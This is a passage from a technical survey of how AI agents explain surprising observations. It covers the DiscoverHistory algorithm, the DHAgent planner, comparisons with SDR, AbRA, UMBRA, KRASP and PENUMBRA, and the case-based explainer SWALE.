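The conditions apply to the whole history, which distinguishes the algorithm from a narrower task that Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call event abduction. In event abduction, the reasoner starts with a set of possible states b at one moment and a set b′ at the next, and looks for an event α such that b′ ⊆ prog(b, α), meaning that α could have produced every state the reasoner now considers possible. This works when the cause lies between the two moments. In the rover's case, nothing unusual happened between t₁ and t₄. The pit had been there since the start, so the agent has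 to correct its beliefs about t₀ to make sense of t₄.

A history can meet all four conditions for plausibility and still be improbable. One in which a supernova and a fuel leak happened on the same afternoon can qualify, and so can a much more ordinary one.

### Repairing the history

DiscoverHistory starts from an explanation. If the explanation contains inconsistencies, the algorithm picks one, makes a changed copy of the explanation for every way of resolving it, and calls itself on each copy. When an explanation has no inconsistencies left, the algorithm checks it for missing events and missing causes, and returns it if it finds none.

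The algorithm can pick any inconsistency without affecting correctness, because a plausible history must resolve all of them. The choice can affect speed, which the 2012 paper does not discuss. An inconsistency (p, o, o′) has three possible repairs.

DiscoverHistory can resolve an inconsistency by adding an event that could have made p true between occurrences o and o′. For each gap between neighbouring points in that interval, it generates one new explanation per event that has p as an effect, so three gaps and four such events yield twelve explanations. The new event's preconditions may conflict with the rest of the history, so resolving one inconsistency can create others.

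DiscoverHistory can remove o or o′ if it is an event that may never have happened. It cannot remove observations or the agent's own actions, because the agent is certain of them. An event that did not happen must have lacked a precondition, since otherwise the fourth condition would require it to occur. For each precondition of the removed event, the algorithm therefore generates an explanation with a stand-in at the same point. The stand-in has no effects, and its only precondition is that the removed event's precondition was false. It also prevents the algorithm from adding the event back there, because the event and the stand-in would need opposite values of the same fact at the same time.

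If p is hidden and o is the first observation, the agent may have started with a wrong assumption about p. To account for this, DiscoverHistory adds a special event at t₀ that has no preconditions and whose only effect is to make p true.

Another rule stops the search from repeatedly adding and removing the same event. In their 2015 paper, Molineaux and Aha forbid removing anything that the same search has added. The 2012 pseudocode instead forbids removing events in χ₀, the agent's initial explanation. If χ₀ is the explanation from which the search starts, this would rule out the removal that the 2012 paper's own example needs, so the 2015 wording is safer to follow.

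The final check covers the second and fourth conditions. If an event has no proximate cause, the algorithm discards the explanation. If an event that should have occurred is missing, the algorithm adds it and, if this creates new inconsistencies, continues the search. The check has to skip the stand-ins and the assumptions about the starting state, since nothing triggers them.

### From a failed drive to a hidden pit

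In the rover's case, DiscoverHistory begins its search with the two inconsistencies between t₃ and t₄. It cannot apply the third repair to either one, because a rover's location is observable and the earlier occurrence is not the first observation.

Molineaux and colleagues first try adding an event. The rover was not at L1 in the last observation, so perhaps it reached L1 and then moved on. A second Rover-Moves event between t₃ and t₄ would resolve that inconsistency. But the event requires the rover to be attempting to move east, and the first move ended that attempt, so adding a second creates a new inconsistency between the two moves. The other original inconsistency also remains, since a rover that has gone further east is still not at L0.

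Removing the predicted event works better. Without the move at t₃, the last occurrence relevant to the rover's location is the observation at t₁, which agrees with the one at t₄. Both inconsistencies disappear together. The algorithm must now say why the move did not happen, and it generates an explanation for each precondition:

- *The rover was not at L0.* This conflicts with the observation at t₁.
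- *The rover was not attempting to move east.* This conflicts with the action at t₂, which started the attempt.
- *There was a pit at L0.* This conflicts with the assumption at t₀ that there was none.

All three leave an inconsistency, but only the pit is a hidden fact that goes back to the first observation, so the algorithm can suppose that it was there from the start. The preconditions of Rover-Moves then no longer hold at t₃, so the final check does not put the event back. The check adds any other events in the model that a pit would trigger. The resulting plausible history differs from the original by two changes, the removed move and the supposed pit.

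The rest of the history can block this route. If the rover had visited L0 before and driven out without trouble, that earlier move would also have required firm ground at L0. The move would then replace the first observation as the last occurrence relevant to the pit, and the third repair would no longer apply. This is reasonable, because a pit that had been there from the start would have stopped the rover the first time.

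Other surprises call for an added event. In the same domain, driving over a sandy location covers the rover in sand, and a windy location clears it. Suppose the rover can detect sand on itself. It observes sand on itself at location A, drives to the next location, B, and observes none. Something must have removed the sand, and wind at B is a candidate. This event requires B to be windy, which the agent had assumed to be false, so the algorithm adds the event and then supposes that B was windy all along. Wind at A can't explain the change because it would have cleared the sand before the rover observed it there, and the final check would reveal the contradiction.

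The supposition about B, made to explain why the rover was clean, may also improve a prediction about steering, because wind can confuse the compass. If the other preconditions of that event hold, the final check adds the event too, and the agent expects the next drive to go astray before it has seen anything wrong with the compass.

### Fewest changes first

Several plausible histories may fit the same observations. Molineaux and colleagues rank them by the number of repairs needed to reach them from the starting explanation, preferring those that need fewer. The algorithm enforces this preference by iterative deepening, examining every explanation within one repair of the starting point, then every explanation within two, and so on. It stops at the first depth where it finds a plausible explanation and returns all the plausible explanations at that depth. For the stuck rover, it finds no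 plausible explanation within one repair and finds the pit within two.

Starting again at each new depth adds relatively little work because most of the explanations are in the deepest layer. If each explanation has five possible repairs, a single pass down to depth seven examines about 98,000 explanations, while iterative deepening examines about 122,000, a quarter more. Iterative deepening also never has to store a whole layer.

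The ranking counts only repairs, not the events that the final check adds, because those follow from what is already in the history. An explanation with one supposed hidden fact that sets off ten events therefore ranks above one with two unconnected suppositions and no further consequences. This suits a world in which events follow from hidden facts. Every repair also has the same weight, whether it supposes a rare supernova or an everyday gust of wind, so when two explanations tie, the algorithm has no basis for choosing the more likely one.

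Molineaux and colleagues show that the search is finite, with a maximum depth of |C| · (2|E|)² and a maximum branching factor of |E|, where C is the set of occurrences in the explanation and E is the set of possible event occurrences. These bounds are too large to guarantee that the search ends quickly. On the six-by-six grid in their experiments, a rover can step from one location to a neighbouring one in 120 ways, so the moves of three rovers alone make 360 possible events. For a history of 20 occurrences, the maximum depth is then over ten million.

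In practice, a fixed limit on the number of repairs bounds the search. The 2012 experiments used a limit of seven, so the deepest layer holds 128 explanations if each has two possible repairs, and ten million if each has ten. Molineaux and Aha report in their 2014 paper that two to ten is the typical range. That paper used an extended version of the algorithm with a limit of 50, and each search still took less than ten minutes. The searches therefore ended far short of the worst case, though ten minutes would be too long for a robot in traffic.

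### The agent around the algorithm

DHAgent receives a list of tasks and an initial observation. It assumes that every hidden fact is false and asks its planner for a plan that would work in that one world. The planner is a version of SHOP2, which breaks tasks down into smaller tasks until it arrives at actions, and this version can predict the events that the actions will trigger. DHAgent can therefore reject a plan that a predicted event would ruin, or use a helpful event as part of a plan. It then goes through the plan as follows:

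1. Take the next action from the plan and add it to the current explanation.
2. Add the events that the action should trigger, which gives the agent its expectation.
3. Carry out the action, receive an observation and add that too.
4. If the explanation now contains an inconsistency, run DiscoverHistory and adopt the first explanation it returns. If it returns none, start a new history from the latest observation.
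5. After any such change, work out the present state from the new explanation and make a new plan from there.

The loop ends when no actions remain, either because the agent has accomplished its tasks or because it can no longer do so.

An explanation is about the past, and a planner needs to know about the present. The agent gets from one to the other by projection, which Molineaux and Aha define in their 2014 paper. The rule is the one familiar from the event calculus, applied to occurrences:

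proj(t) = {p : ∃o with *knownafter*(p, o) and occ(o) ≺ t, and no o′ with *knownafter*(¬p, o′) and occ(o) ≺ occ(o′) ≺ t},

where occ(o) is the point at which o occurred. The pit at L0 was there at t₀ and nothing has filled it in, so it is there now. The new plan can begin by digging the rover out, which costs a good deal of energy in this domain and would be pointless on firm ground. If the rover comes back to L0 later, the agent will still have the pit on record.

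DHAgent keeps its other assumptions, including that there are no pits except at L0, and it considers only one possible world at a time. It derives its beliefs by running that world forward from a starting state, and when surprised, it replaces the starting state. A wrong assumption with no observable consequences can therefore persist indefinitely.

DHAgent adopts the first explanation and discards any others that need equally few repairs, although DiscoverHistory has already found them. Which explanation comes first depends on the order in which the algorithm tries events and gaps. If the adopted explanation is wrong, the agent can take back its events and assumptions once a later observation contradicts them, but until then it plans from a wrong history.

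When the search finds nothing, the agent discards its history and treats its latest observation as the first, because any extension of the old explanation would contain the same contradiction. But the search may have failed because the right explanation lay beyond the depth limit, and the agent cannot tell which happened. Restarting also resets all hidden facts to false, including pits that the agent had correctly identified. This often does little harm. A rover that forgets it is in a pit will try to drive, fail to move, and infer the pit again from a short new history, wasting only one drive. Forgetting a pit at the far end of the route may do more harm. The 2015 version of the agent keeps its existing explanations when a search fails.

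*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) presents SDR, a planner by Shani and Brafman that deals with the same kind of uncertainty without reconstructing events. SDR stores only a description of the possible starting states. To find out whether a fact holds now, it works backwards through its actions and observations to what must have been true at the start, and checks whether that is compatible with the description. This step, called regression, would also let SDR infer a pit from a stuck rover, but it would not reconstruct the events in between.

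SDR plans for a sample of possible starting states and replans when it does not know that the next action's preconditions hold, whereas DHAgent replans as soon as anything contradicts its explanation. Molineaux and colleagues argue that SDR will therefore carry out some steps of a plan that is already bound to fail. However, DHAgent searches the past and replans even when the surprise has no bearing on its tasks. SDR also has a theoretical advantage. Under certain assumptions about how the domain's states connect, an idealised version with a complete description of the possible starting states will reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. Molineaux and colleagues prove nothing comparable for DHAgent and leave the theoretical properties of their approach to future work. They support it with experiments in which DHAgent achieved more goals than a version of itself without explanation.

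By 2014 ARTUE, the agent that forms its own goals, was also using DiscoverHistory for its explanations, so a hidden fact it had assumed could influence which goals it chose.

### What the model leaves out

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues mention four sources of uncertainty in reasoning about a changing world: fallible knowledge, erroneous perception, exogenous actions and failed actions. The 2012 model handles fallible knowledge well when that knowledge concerns hidden facts. It can also represent a failed action as an attempt that was not followed by the expected event. It has no natural way to represent erroneous perception, exogenous actions or some common features of physical environments.

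Chance is one of these. The experiments used randomness only to set up the starting state, for example by giving each location a one-in-ten chance of having a pit. After that, everything was deterministic. Suppose a wheel slips on about one attempt in five on the same patch of ground. No single hidden fact about the ground could explain this, because it would predict the same outcome each time. A designer could introduce a separate hidden fact for every attempt, but then explaining one slip would not help predict the next.

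The model also has no durations. PDDL+ allows actions that take a fixed time and processes that change quantities continuously, but a DiscoverHistory explanation represents time only as a sequence of points. Events are instantaneous and follow an action or another event. A slow leak that nobody triggers, or an effect that arrives twenty minutes after its cause, has to be represented as a series of separate steps. Molineaux and colleagues list actions and events with lasting effects as future work.

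Faulty sensors are another limitation because the algorithm never questions an observation. If a sensor reports the rover at the wrong location, DiscoverHistory will look for events that would have moved it there, and may find some. A designer can reduce this problem by representing the rover's actual and reported locations separately and writing events that change the report. Molineaux and Aha do this for a satellite positioning signal in their 2015 paper. DiscoverHistory can then explain a false report as it would any other fact, but only for errors that the designer foresaw.

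The same limit applies to events. If the rover's model did not include pits, Rover-Moves would have only two preconditions: that the rover is at L0 and that it is attempting to move. The first agrees with an observation and the second with the agent's own action, so neither can explain the failure. Unless another event in the model explains it, the search finds nothing, and the agent starts a new history and tries the same drive again, with the same result. Molineaux and Aha's 2014 paper treats this kind of failure as a sign that the model lacks an event.

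Exogenous actions pose a different problem, which adding more events to the model would not solve. An event must occur whenever its preconditions hold, but a person who could pull a lamp cord usually does not. If a designer described the pull as an event, the agent would have to conclude that the person pulled the cord at every opportunity. The 2012 model cannot represent someone who could have acted at many points but chose to act only once.

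## Keeping an explanation up to date among other agents

The 2012 version of DiscoverHistory cannot represent a soldier's choice to set off along a path at any moment or stay where he is. A robot working alongside him has to infer what he has done, and often it has not seen him do it because many robotic sensors take readings only at intervals. Molineaux and Aha (2015) give the example of a robot accompanying an army patrol that suddenly comes under fire. If the robot recognises that the soldiers are taking cover, it can help them.

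People keep acting between the robot's observations, and each unseen action changes the facts on which its next prediction depends. If the robot's history doesn't record that a soldier left the starting point, the robot will keep predicting that he is there. The robot therefore has to check its explanation against every observation and repair it before the error spreads to later predictions.

### The space of possible histories

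Task, Wilson and colleagues (2018) describe the online iterative explanation problem, in which an agent must maintain a complete, plausible history of what may have happened so far. The agent must update this history with each new observation and keep it consistent with all of them. Task and colleagues treat the problem as a variant of explanatory diagnosis for agents that choose their own goals, because such agents need hypotheses about hidden features of the present.

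They study the problem's solution space, the set of all explanations consistent with the observations so far. Let Hₙ be this set after n observations. Any history that agrees with the first n + 1 observations begins with a history that agrees with the first n. The agent could therefore obtain Hₙ₊₁ by extending each history in Hₙ with everything that might have happened next and discarding the extensions that contradict the new observation. This is the filtering step described earlier for sets of states, applied to whole histories. An agent that stored the complete set would never have to retract anything. The set is usually far too large to store, so most agents keep one history or a few and must search for another when a new observation contradicts them all.

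Some differences between the histories in the set matter more than others. Which way the robot should go may depend on whether a soldier left to scout ahead or to fetch help, but whether he left before or after tying his bootlace is unlikely to affect anything the robot does. Task and colleagues distinguish important from unimportant uncertainty and offer formal tools for exploring how the space changes as the agent acts. They first use the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about sequences of actions, and then a more intuitive account based on sets of states. They present this analysis as groundwork for faster and less risky algorithms.

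Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use the term extrapolation for a closely related task, in which an agent only observes and tries to work out what changed at each point in time. The patrol robot also acts, so it must separate the effects of its own actions from the effects of other agents' actions.

### Actions that somebody chose

Molineaux and Aha extend DiscoverHistory to handle other agents by specifying which agent performs each action. Actions, unlike events, need no proximate cause, so the algorithm can suppose that another agent acted at any point where the action's preconditions held. Such an exogenous action counts as an assumption, like a supposed fact about the initial state. Events remain deterministic, so once the agent has assumed an action, it can work out which events the action must have triggered.

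Unseen actions by other agents involve more unknown details than unseen events in a world without people. If a soldier has left the starting point, the robot may not know where he is going or why. If three soldiers have left and each could be going to any of ten destinations, a robot that listed every combination would have a thousand histories. If a detail is continuous, such as an exact position, there may be infinitely many.

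The 2015 version leaves these details open by letting an action or event contain an unbound variable, a placeholder for a value the agent does not yet know. "Member 2 moved to *d* along route 1" then covers all ten destinations. An explanation becomes a triple (O, R, C). O is the set of occurrences (written C in the 2012 notation) and R is their order, as before, while C is now a list of constraints on the variables, such as that *d* is not the starting point. Facts also take values instead of being true or false, and each has a default that the agent assumes until something contradicts it.

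Open details make it harder to say when two occurrences contradict each other. If one leaves a soldier at *d* and another requires him to be at the checkpoint, they conflict unless *d* is the checkpoint. Molineaux and Aha call such an inconsistency ambiguous, because filling in the variable could remove it. They accordingly define two standards for an explanation:

- A *strictly plausible* explanation meets the four conditions from 2012 and three more. Any two occurrences are either ordered or simultaneous, every action that the agent has added belongs to somebody else, and no variable remains open.
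- An *ambiguously plausible* explanation may keep open variables and ambiguous inconsistencies, provided that each variable has at least one value that its constraints allow. It must meet all the other conditions.

DiscoverHistory stops when it finds an ambiguously plausible explanation, so the robot doesn't have to guess the destination of a soldier who has only just set off. A later observation can supply it. But this looser standard checks the variables one at a time. In principle, each variable could have an allowable value even though no combination of values removes every ambiguous inconsistency, so an explanation could pass when no strictly plausible history corresponds to it.

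### Five repairs and the order in which to make them

The 2015 algorithm can resolve an inconsistency between two occurrences in five ways. Three are the 2012 repairs, extended to add or remove another agent's action as well as an event. When the algorithm adds an action or event, it leaves open every detail that the inconsistency does not determine.

The two new repairs deal with the ambiguity this creates. In the first, DiscoverHistory can fill in a variable so that the two occurrences agree, or so that an event already in the history accounts for the change. In the latter case, it also places that event between the two occurrences. In the second repair, if it has not settled which occurrence came first, it can put them in the order that removes the conflict.

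Every inconsistency must eventually go, but the order in which the algorithm takes them affects how much it has to search. Molineaux and Aha have it take the first kind on this list that it finds:

1. inconsistencies with only one possible repair, or none
2. those involving the latest assumption
3. those involving the latest event to enter the history
4. those involving an assumption whose place in the order is still unsettled
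5. those involving any other occurrence whose place is unsettled
6. ambiguous inconsistencies

Within each kind, it selects the inconsistency with the fewest possible repairs. An inconsistency with a single repair adds no branches to the search, and one with no repair means the explanation cannot be repaired. The rest of the list guides the search towards one well-placed assumption, such as "member 2 left after the third observation".

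Once the algorithm has such an assumption, it works out the consequences by event projection, which adds every event whose preconditions hold, like the final check in the 2012 version. If a projected event matches one that the algorithm had hypothesised with some details missing, the complete version replaces the incomplete one. Deducing ten events takes much less computation than hypothesising them, because each hypothesis would multiply the number of candidate histories.

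### A soldier leaves the starting point

Molineaux and Aha illustrate the algorithm with a simulated military domain called Autonomous Squad Member, in which a robot carries equipment for a patrol. The robot follows the team leader, member 1, and receives reports from the soldiers' GPS transponders. After its first three observations, it has no reason to think that member 2 has left the starting point. In the fourth, he is at an unnamed location and on route 1, so there are two discrepancies.

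The discrepancy about member 2's location has only one possible repair, so the algorithm first adds a GPS update between the third and fourth observations. The update makes his reported location match his real one, which means he really was at the unnamed location. It also reports his route, which the algorithm leaves as a variable.

This repair creates four new inconsistencies. Member 2 was at the starting point in the first observation, and nothing in the history has moved him. By default he is on no route, and the value of the variable does not yet count as a route at all. The fourth observation also names route 1, whereas the update names only the variable. The algorithm resolves one of these in three ways, which produces three candidate explanations. (The text of the paper names the inconsistency about the starting location as the one resolved, but all three repairs concern the route.)

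To decide which candidate to develop first, the search adds up five costs:

- *Age* is the number of observations between the earliest occurrence added in this search and the present.
- *Precedence ambiguity* counts, for each event and action, the observations that it might have come either before or after.
- *Assumption cost* is 10 for each exogenous action or supposed starting fact.
- *Event load* is 6 for each event that the algorithm added as a hypothesis.
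- *Search depth* is the number of steps from the original explanation.

| Candidate | Age | Precedence ambiguity | Assumptions | Events | Depth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 2 moved onto a route | 0 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Member 2 was on a route from the start | 3 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 21 |
| Member 2 was on no route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

In the first candidate, the move is one assumption and adds 10 to the total. The GPS update adds 6, and the two repairs so far add 2 for depth. The move must have come after the first observation and before the update, but it could have come before or after the second and third observations, which adds 2 more, for a total of 20.

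The third candidate has by far the lowest cost, so a best-first search, which always develops the lowest-cost candidate available, turns to it next. This candidate still conflicts with the fourth observation, because an update that reports no route cannot explain a report of route 1. A low cost therefore means only that an explanation has assumed little so far, possibly because it has not yet accounted for the evidence.

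After more searching, DiscoverHistory finds an explanation in which member 2 left the starting point along route 1 after the third observation. The departure's place in the order of events is now settled, which removes the precedence ambiguity, but the explanation is four steps deep and its cost is still 20. Event projection then adds two events in which member 1 and member 3 see what member 2 is doing. These events have no cost of their own, but the extra step raises the total to 21. No unambiguous inconsistency remains, so the search returns this explanation. It leaves open member 2's destination, which a later observation may reveal, and his activity, which will stay unknown because nothing the robot observes is evidence about it.

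### What the costs favour

The 2012 search returned the explanations that needed the fewest repairs. The 2015 search returns the first ambiguously plausible explanation it finds, which Molineaux and Aha state may not be the best one. They give assumptions a larger penalty than hypothesised events, so the search tends to find histories in which a few choices by other agents account for everything else.

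Molineaux and Aha justify the age term by arguing that the agent would probably have noticed an old mistake earlier. That is reasonable for a soldier in plain view but less convincing for a hidden fact that the agent has had no chance to check. For example, a robot might discover at its twentieth observation that a path it has never used is blocked. Assuming that the path was blocked from the start costs 10 for the assumption and 19 for age. Two unseen actions since the last observation cost only 20 together, plus a little for depth, so the search would consider an old obstruction only after considering that somebody had fetched a log and laid it across the path.

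As in 2012, the ranking does not depend on likelihood, so a soldier following his orders and a soldier deserting both get a penalty of 10. Molineaux and Aha chose their weights so that age, assumptions and events would have similar ranges in the patrol domain, and they say that both the weights and the choice of terms need more investigation.

### Testing it against a forward search

Abductive systems have a reputation for being slow, and Molineaux and Aha wanted to show that DiscoverHistory could keep up with events. They compared it with their own program, the Deductive Explanation Generator. They drew on diagnosis as planning, which earlier results suggested was the most efficient approach, but existing systems of that kind construct a history from scratch instead of modifying one as new observations arrive.

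Their generator works forwards. After each observation, it extends every stored explanation with each action that another agent could have performed and works out the consequences. It keeps the explanations that agree with the observation. The explanations soon exceed the available memory, so the program keeps a random sample of 10 in one version and 30 in another. If none of the sample can be extended to fit a new observation, it stops generating explanations and keeps returning the last ones it had.

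The researchers ran each of the three conditions ten times from the same starting state, with three simulated squad members whose choices varied from run to run. About 400 facts described a typical state. By the end of a run, DiscoverHistory's explanation usually contained more than 100 actions and 400 events.

They scored each explanation against the true history. Precision is the share of the inferred actions and events that really happened, and recall is the share of the real ones that the agent inferred. In both scores, an action with open variables earned only partial credit. The move inferred for member 2 would lose a third of its credit because two of its six details were missing.

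DiscoverHistory's partial precision and recall were similar to those of the generator that kept 30 explanations, and somewhat higher by the end. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals lay entirely above that generator's from the 36th observation onwards for precision and from the 63rd for recall. It was clearly ahead of the 10-explanation generator after 12 observations in precision and 42 in recall. The smaller sample sometimes contained no history that could explain the next observation, and the explanations the generator then repeated became less accurate as more events occurred. The scoring favoured the generator, because Molineaux and Aha reported the most accurate explanation that each agent held, and a robot with 30 explanations would be unable to identify that one.

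None of the three had a partial recall far above 0.8. Some actions and events took place where the robot could not observe their effects. The robot might infer a few of them later, but no explanation algorithm can recover an event that does not affect the robot's observations.

The difference in speed was much larger:

| Condition | Explanation time per run | Time per observation |
|---|---|---|
| Generator keeping 10 explanations | 94.0 minutes | 45.2 seconds |
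| Generator keeping 30 explanations | 425.6 minutes | 176.1 seconds |
| DiscoverHistory | 5.4 minutes | 2.2 seconds |

A new observation arrived every 45.5 simulated seconds on average. The generator with 10 explanations would have used almost all of that time, leaving almost none for planning, even though some of its runs stopped explaining early. With 30 explanations, it would have fallen three observations behind while explaining one. DiscoverHistory needed about a twentieth of that interval between observations.

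Molineaux and Aha attribute the advantage to the number of possible actions. The generator has to consider everything that anybody could have done, while DiscoverHistory considers only what could have produced the fact to be explained. Each step of DiscoverHistory's search takes more computation, but there are far fewer steps. The same should hold in other domains where people have many options and the observations are informative. Where an observation could have many causes, working backwards also has to consider many possibilities, and the patrol experiment does not test that case.

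The comparison was also limited by its simple baseline, a generator that extends a random sample of histories. Sampling that favoured likely histories might have needed fewer of them. The experiment was run in simulation, with one domain and one starting state. It measured whether the agent knew what had happened, not whether that knowledge improved the agent's actions.

### Keeping a single account

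Other researchers have built programs that extend an explanation incrementally without the kind of domain model DiscoverHistory uses. In *A Computational Account of Everyday Abductive Inference*, Bridewell and Langley (2011) present AbRA as a model of how people make sense of events. They argue that people usually build one explanation and add to it, and seldom compare several.

AbRA's knowledge consists of rules, such as that a person with a fever and a cough has flu. In each cycle it selects one belief, finds the rules that mention it, and applies one of them, assuming any parts of the rule that it cannot match. It chooses the rule by scoring how well each rule's statements connect with its existing beliefs. Suppose Ann has a symptom, and the symptom is a fever. The flu rule contains five statements, counting its conclusion, and two of them match these observations, so it scores 2/5. Food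 poisoning, which also involves a fever, scores the same. Lung cancer, which in this set of rules involves a cough and yellow teeth, scores 1/5. AbRA also looks ahead for rules that would link Ann's fever to its other beliefs. If those include the belief that Bob, who works on the same project, has a cough, it concludes that both have flu.

Bridewell and Langley also tested AbRA on recognising plans, using 100 sequences of actions. It identified the overall plan in 70 per cent of cases when given the complete sequence, but in 11 per cent when given only the first quarter of the actions. Its precision on the details of the plan fell only from 74 to 64 per cent, while its recall fell from 85 to 29, so its early inferences were nearly as reliable but covered much less of the plan. A robot helping people while they carry out a plan will usually have only a partial sequence to work from.

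Keeping a single explanation causes problems when it is wrong. Bridewell and Langley acknowledge that AbRA cannot detect a conflict between an earlier belief and a new fact, revise its beliefs, or reason about the order of events. An agent with these limits could conclude that member 2 was resting at the starting point and then add his departure along route 1 to the same explanation.

UMBRA, which Meadows, Langley and Emery (2013) used to understand plans, also adds to its explanation incrementally. It reasons about what other agents believe and want, including what one agent believes about another's goals. Molineaux and Aha point out that UMBRA infers intentions from observed actions, whereas DiscoverHistory infers actions from observed states. An agent could do both, first inferring that a soldier moved and then inferring why. UMBRA's creators did not at first define it formally, and Gabaldon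 and Langley set out to do so in *Dialogue Understanding in a Logic of Action and Belief*.

Sridharan, Meadows and Colaco (2016), in *A Tale of Many Explanations*, tried UMBRA and KRASP, a system based on answer-set programming, on seven small scenarios involving a robot waiter. In the simplest, a customer the robot believed was waiting turns up at a table it believed was empty. Both systems infer that a waiter seated him. In another scenario, the robot goes to a customer's supposed location and finds nobody there. KRASP returns two explanations, that the customer moved away and that he was never waiting there. UMBRA returns only the explanation that he left the building, whose cost in UMBRA is no higher than that of the alternatives.

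UMBRA's cost function can lead it to absurd assumptions when it lacks constraints to rule them out. In one scenario, a robot picks up a dish and carries it to a table. The cost function heavily penalized assuming a new dish with all its properties, so UMBRA assumed that the robot was a dish. KRASP avoids such mistakes because its designers must declare every object and action beforehand, but it cannot reason about anything they left out. When Sridharan and colleagues allowed more time between two observations of a meal, KRASP also gave a separate explanation for each moment when the order could have been mixed up, though the exact moment was unimportant.

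Neither system handled revision well. Once UMBRA has made an inference, it can only revise its explanation by rebuilding it from scratch, and the usual way of running KRASP also starts again with each new input. Sridharan and colleagues did not measure how long this takes, and seven hand-made scenarios cannot show how often either system would be right in a working restaurant. The scenarios do suggest that DiscoverHistory's ability to remove an event is useful, because it lets an agent correct one mistake and keep the rest of its history.

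PENUMBRA, a later system in the same line as UMBRA, can revise its beliefs and keep rival explanations separate. *Scaling Challenges in Explanatory Reasoning* (Langley and Sridharan, 2021) gives an example in which Abe has some cash and Bob has a car. Later, Abe has the car, which he may have bought or stolen. PENUMBRA stores each belief once and marks it with the explanations in which it does not hold, so the two explanations can share the beliefs they have in common. If it then learns that Abe gave his money to Bob, it drops the theft explanation. These marks resemble the labels in de Kleer's truth maintenance system.

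### A history that keeps growing

An agent's explanation gets longer however the agent revises it. The figures from the patrol experiment imply roughly 145 observations per run, or a little under two hours of simulated time. In that time the explanation grew to more than 500 actions and events. At the same rate, a robot patrolling for ten hours would finish with over 2,500, each adding to what the next search may have to consider.

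Langley and Sridharan give a formula that shows how quickly the work can grow in PENUMBRA. The time to select the next rule is proportional to

D · (B + 1)^(A − 1),

where D is the number of rules that mention the type of belief under consideration, B is the number of stored beliefs of each type, and A is the number of conditions in a rule. The total number of rules does not matter, because the system looks up only the relevant ones. But with three conditions per rule, 10 stored beliefs of each type give 121 combinations to consider for each relevant rule, and 100 give 10,201. Langley and Sridharan suggest that the system could choose its next focus from only the most recent beliefs. That limits the cost of choosing, but older beliefs would still take part in the matching, so the formula would still apply.

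DiscoverHistory has the same difficulty, because its explanation covers the agent's entire life. In 2014 Anderson, Vattam and Aha, in *NI-DiscoverHistory*, proposed dividing that history into narratives, much as people seem to divide their experience into episodes. A narrative would be a self-contained stretch of occurrences, and a meta-narrative would describe what a group of narratives has in common and their order. In a scouting mission, for example, the team might reach a checkpoint, report success and then wait for orders. The agent could then reason about a few narratives instead of thousands of occurrences. Anderson and colleagues contrast this with forgetting, which also keeps an agent's memory small but discards information without regard to how it fits together.

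Their paper contains no results, but it describes three planned tests. The first measures how much the existing system slows down or achieves less over longer and longer lifetimes. The second checks that narratives do no harm over short lifetimes, and the third checks whether they help over long ones. The version of DiscoverHistory that Molineaux and Aha tested a year later still kept one history for the whole run.

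Anderson and colleagues also do not specify how the agent would decide where one narrative ends and the next begins, and a badly placed boundary could hide the cause of a later surprise. Suppose member 2 leaves a piece of equipment behind at the first checkpoint, and the robot closes that narrative believing that he still has it. Two hours later he cannot make his report. An agent that searches only the current narrative will look for a cause since the last checkpoint, such as a fault in his radio. To find the real cause, it must be able to reopen a closed narrative, and it needs some sign that the cause might be there.

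## Explaining a surprise from stored cases

DiscoverHistory assembles every explanation from small pieces, its descriptions of single actions and events. Another family of explainers starts from a complete explanation of some earlier surprise and alters it to fit the new one. This is a kind of case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a problem by adapting the solution to a similar one. Leake (1995), in *Abduction, Experience, and Goals*, rests the method on the principle that similar problems have similar solutions, provided that the world is regular. (The name "case-based explanation" now has a second sense, which Leake discusses in *Case-Based Explanation* (2022): helping people to understand an opaque system by means of comparable cases.)

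### Explanation patterns

Roger Schank's group at Yale developed the approach in the 1980s for programs that read news stories. The group stored each explanation as an explanation pattern, which included the reasoning behind it, so that a program could keep the parts that suited a new situation and replace the rest. *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer* (Schank and Leake, 1989) illustrates the parts of a pattern with the suspicion that somebody has killed a relative for the insurance money.

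| Part of the pattern | In the insurance example |
|---|---|
| The discrepancy it explains | An untimely death |
| When it is likely to be valid | The death was untimely or the dead person heavily insured, and the relatives were unloving or the beneficiary is a suspicious character |
| When it is worth trying even if it does not fit | The dead person was rich, the relatives were unloving, or the beneficiary is a suspicious character |
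| The chain of beliefs | The beneficiary dislikes the policy-holder and wants money; the policy pays out on death; so the beneficiary kills the policy-holder |
| A rule of thumb for planning | One act can bring in money and remove someone disliked |
| Earlier episodes | Deaths in films, mafia killings |

The chain of beliefs resembles a proof, but its premises do not entail the death, since most people who dislike a well-insured relative never kill anyone. It would therefore fail the logical definition of abduction. Leake accepts this because he thinks nobody can write complete rules about everyday life. He cites John McCarthy's remark that a rule about starting a car would have to exclude endless obstacles, including a potato in the tailpipe. In a pattern, each link is only a reason to expect the next step. An explanation can omit most of the causes and still be useful. For example, a driver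 who knows only that the car sometimes fails to start after a cold night can keep it in the garage.

### The death of Swale

Swale, the best three-year-old racehorse in the United States in 1984, died in his stall a few days after a major victory, and nobody ever established why. The program SWALE, which Alex Kass, David Leake and Christopher Owens built under Schank and Chris Riesbeck, reads the story and tries to explain the death.

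SWALE first has to detect an anomaly. Its expected sequence for a racehorse is a few years of racing, a few more on a stud farm and then death, so a death during the racing years is a discrepancy. The program classifies this discrepancy as a premature event, one of 14 types. The researchers derived these types partly from a collection of more than 170 puzzling events and their explanations.

The program then uses the type to retrieve patterns, trying the closest matches first. For the early death of a beagle, it would look for patterns about beagles, then dogs, then other animals. For Swale, it finds that animals are sometimes killed by cars, which does not apply to a closely supervised racehorse. It next looks for anything unusual about the victim. Swale was in exceptionally good physical condition, so it searches for deaths of very fit individuals and finds Jim Fixx, a runner who died when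 jogging overtaxed his heart, which had a hereditary defect. If this also fails, SWALE tries proverbs. "Dead men tell no tales" might suggest that thieves had stolen the horse and killed him to destroy the evidence.

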